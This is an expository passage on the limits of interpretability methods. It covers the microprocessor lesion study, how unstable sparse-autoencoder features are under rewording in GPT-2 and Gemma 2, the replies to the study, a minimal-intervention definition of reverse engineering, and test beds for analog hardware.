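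Engineers already know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using small storage units called registers, and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead toward this description.

An algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type. The researchers then disabled transistors one at a time to see whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that were necessary for some games but not others. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another doesn't, so it would be a mistake to call any of them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The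 methods found real structure in the data, but none of them revealed how the chip processes information.

Activation patching can be misread in the same way, because a patch can show that a component matters for one task without showing what the component does. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the criticism to AI interpretability, describing attention maps, probes and activation patching as correlation maps of systems whose organization nobody has specified. That description is unfair to patching, which is an intervention. But disabling a transistor is also an intervention, and establishing a cause was clearly not enough to show what the transistor did.

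Replaying a digital run reproduces the same features each time, but that doesn't make them a reliable explanation. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) looked for small changes of wording that would alter the features reported by sparse autoencoders and similar tools. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could change about nine of the 20 most active features, averaged over the layers, and having another model rephrase the whole sentence changed about 15. Gemma 2 2B was more stable, with about three and six changes respectively. Some of this comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2's prediction of the next word changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

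### Replies to the microprocessor study

*Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a blog post written soon after the study appeared, questions the premise that the brain works like a computer. If it doesn't, methods that fail on a processor might still succeed on a brain. The objection partly applies to neural networks too. A processor uses the same adder for every program, so the adder's activity reveals little about any particular game. Trained networks may assign parts to tasks more consistently, and researchers designed probes and sparse autoencoders specifically for them. The study therefore doesn't show that interpretability methods fail on neural networks, but its single example is enough to show that complete data and perfect repeatability aren't sufficient for understanding.

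Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, respond by defining "understanding" precisely. Under their definition, someone has reverse-engineered a circuit if they can use a short description of it to name the smallest set of changes that would make it behave in some desired way. Requiring a short description rules out storing a full simulation and trying every change. The definition draws on a point from the neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, that researchers can fully simulate an artificial neural network and still readily admit they don't understand it.

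Gurushankar and Grover then prove that no general procedure can reverse-engineer every system in this sense. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide, for all other programs, whether what they compute has a given nontrivial property. The proof assumes perfect access to the system, and they note that limited, noisy observations would make the task harder. Particular circuits may still be understandable, and they work through several simple ones that are.

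Their definition also suits analog networks, because an analyst can pass the test without reproducing any run exactly. The analyst predicts that changing a few specific conductances will correct a certain mistake, changes them, and checks whether the mistake becomes rarer over many runs.

A more constructive reply is to accept the negative result and adopt the method of checking analysis tools on a fully known system. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) calls this a "seminal principle" and recommends it for research on tinnitus. Jonas and Kording proposed the microprocessor as such a test bed. For analog hardware, researchers could write a small network with a known algorithm onto a crossbar, then apply each interpretability method to both the chip and an exact digital copy. If a method found the algorithm in the copy but not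 on the chip, the hardware would be the cause of the failure. If it failed on both, better repeatability would not have helped.
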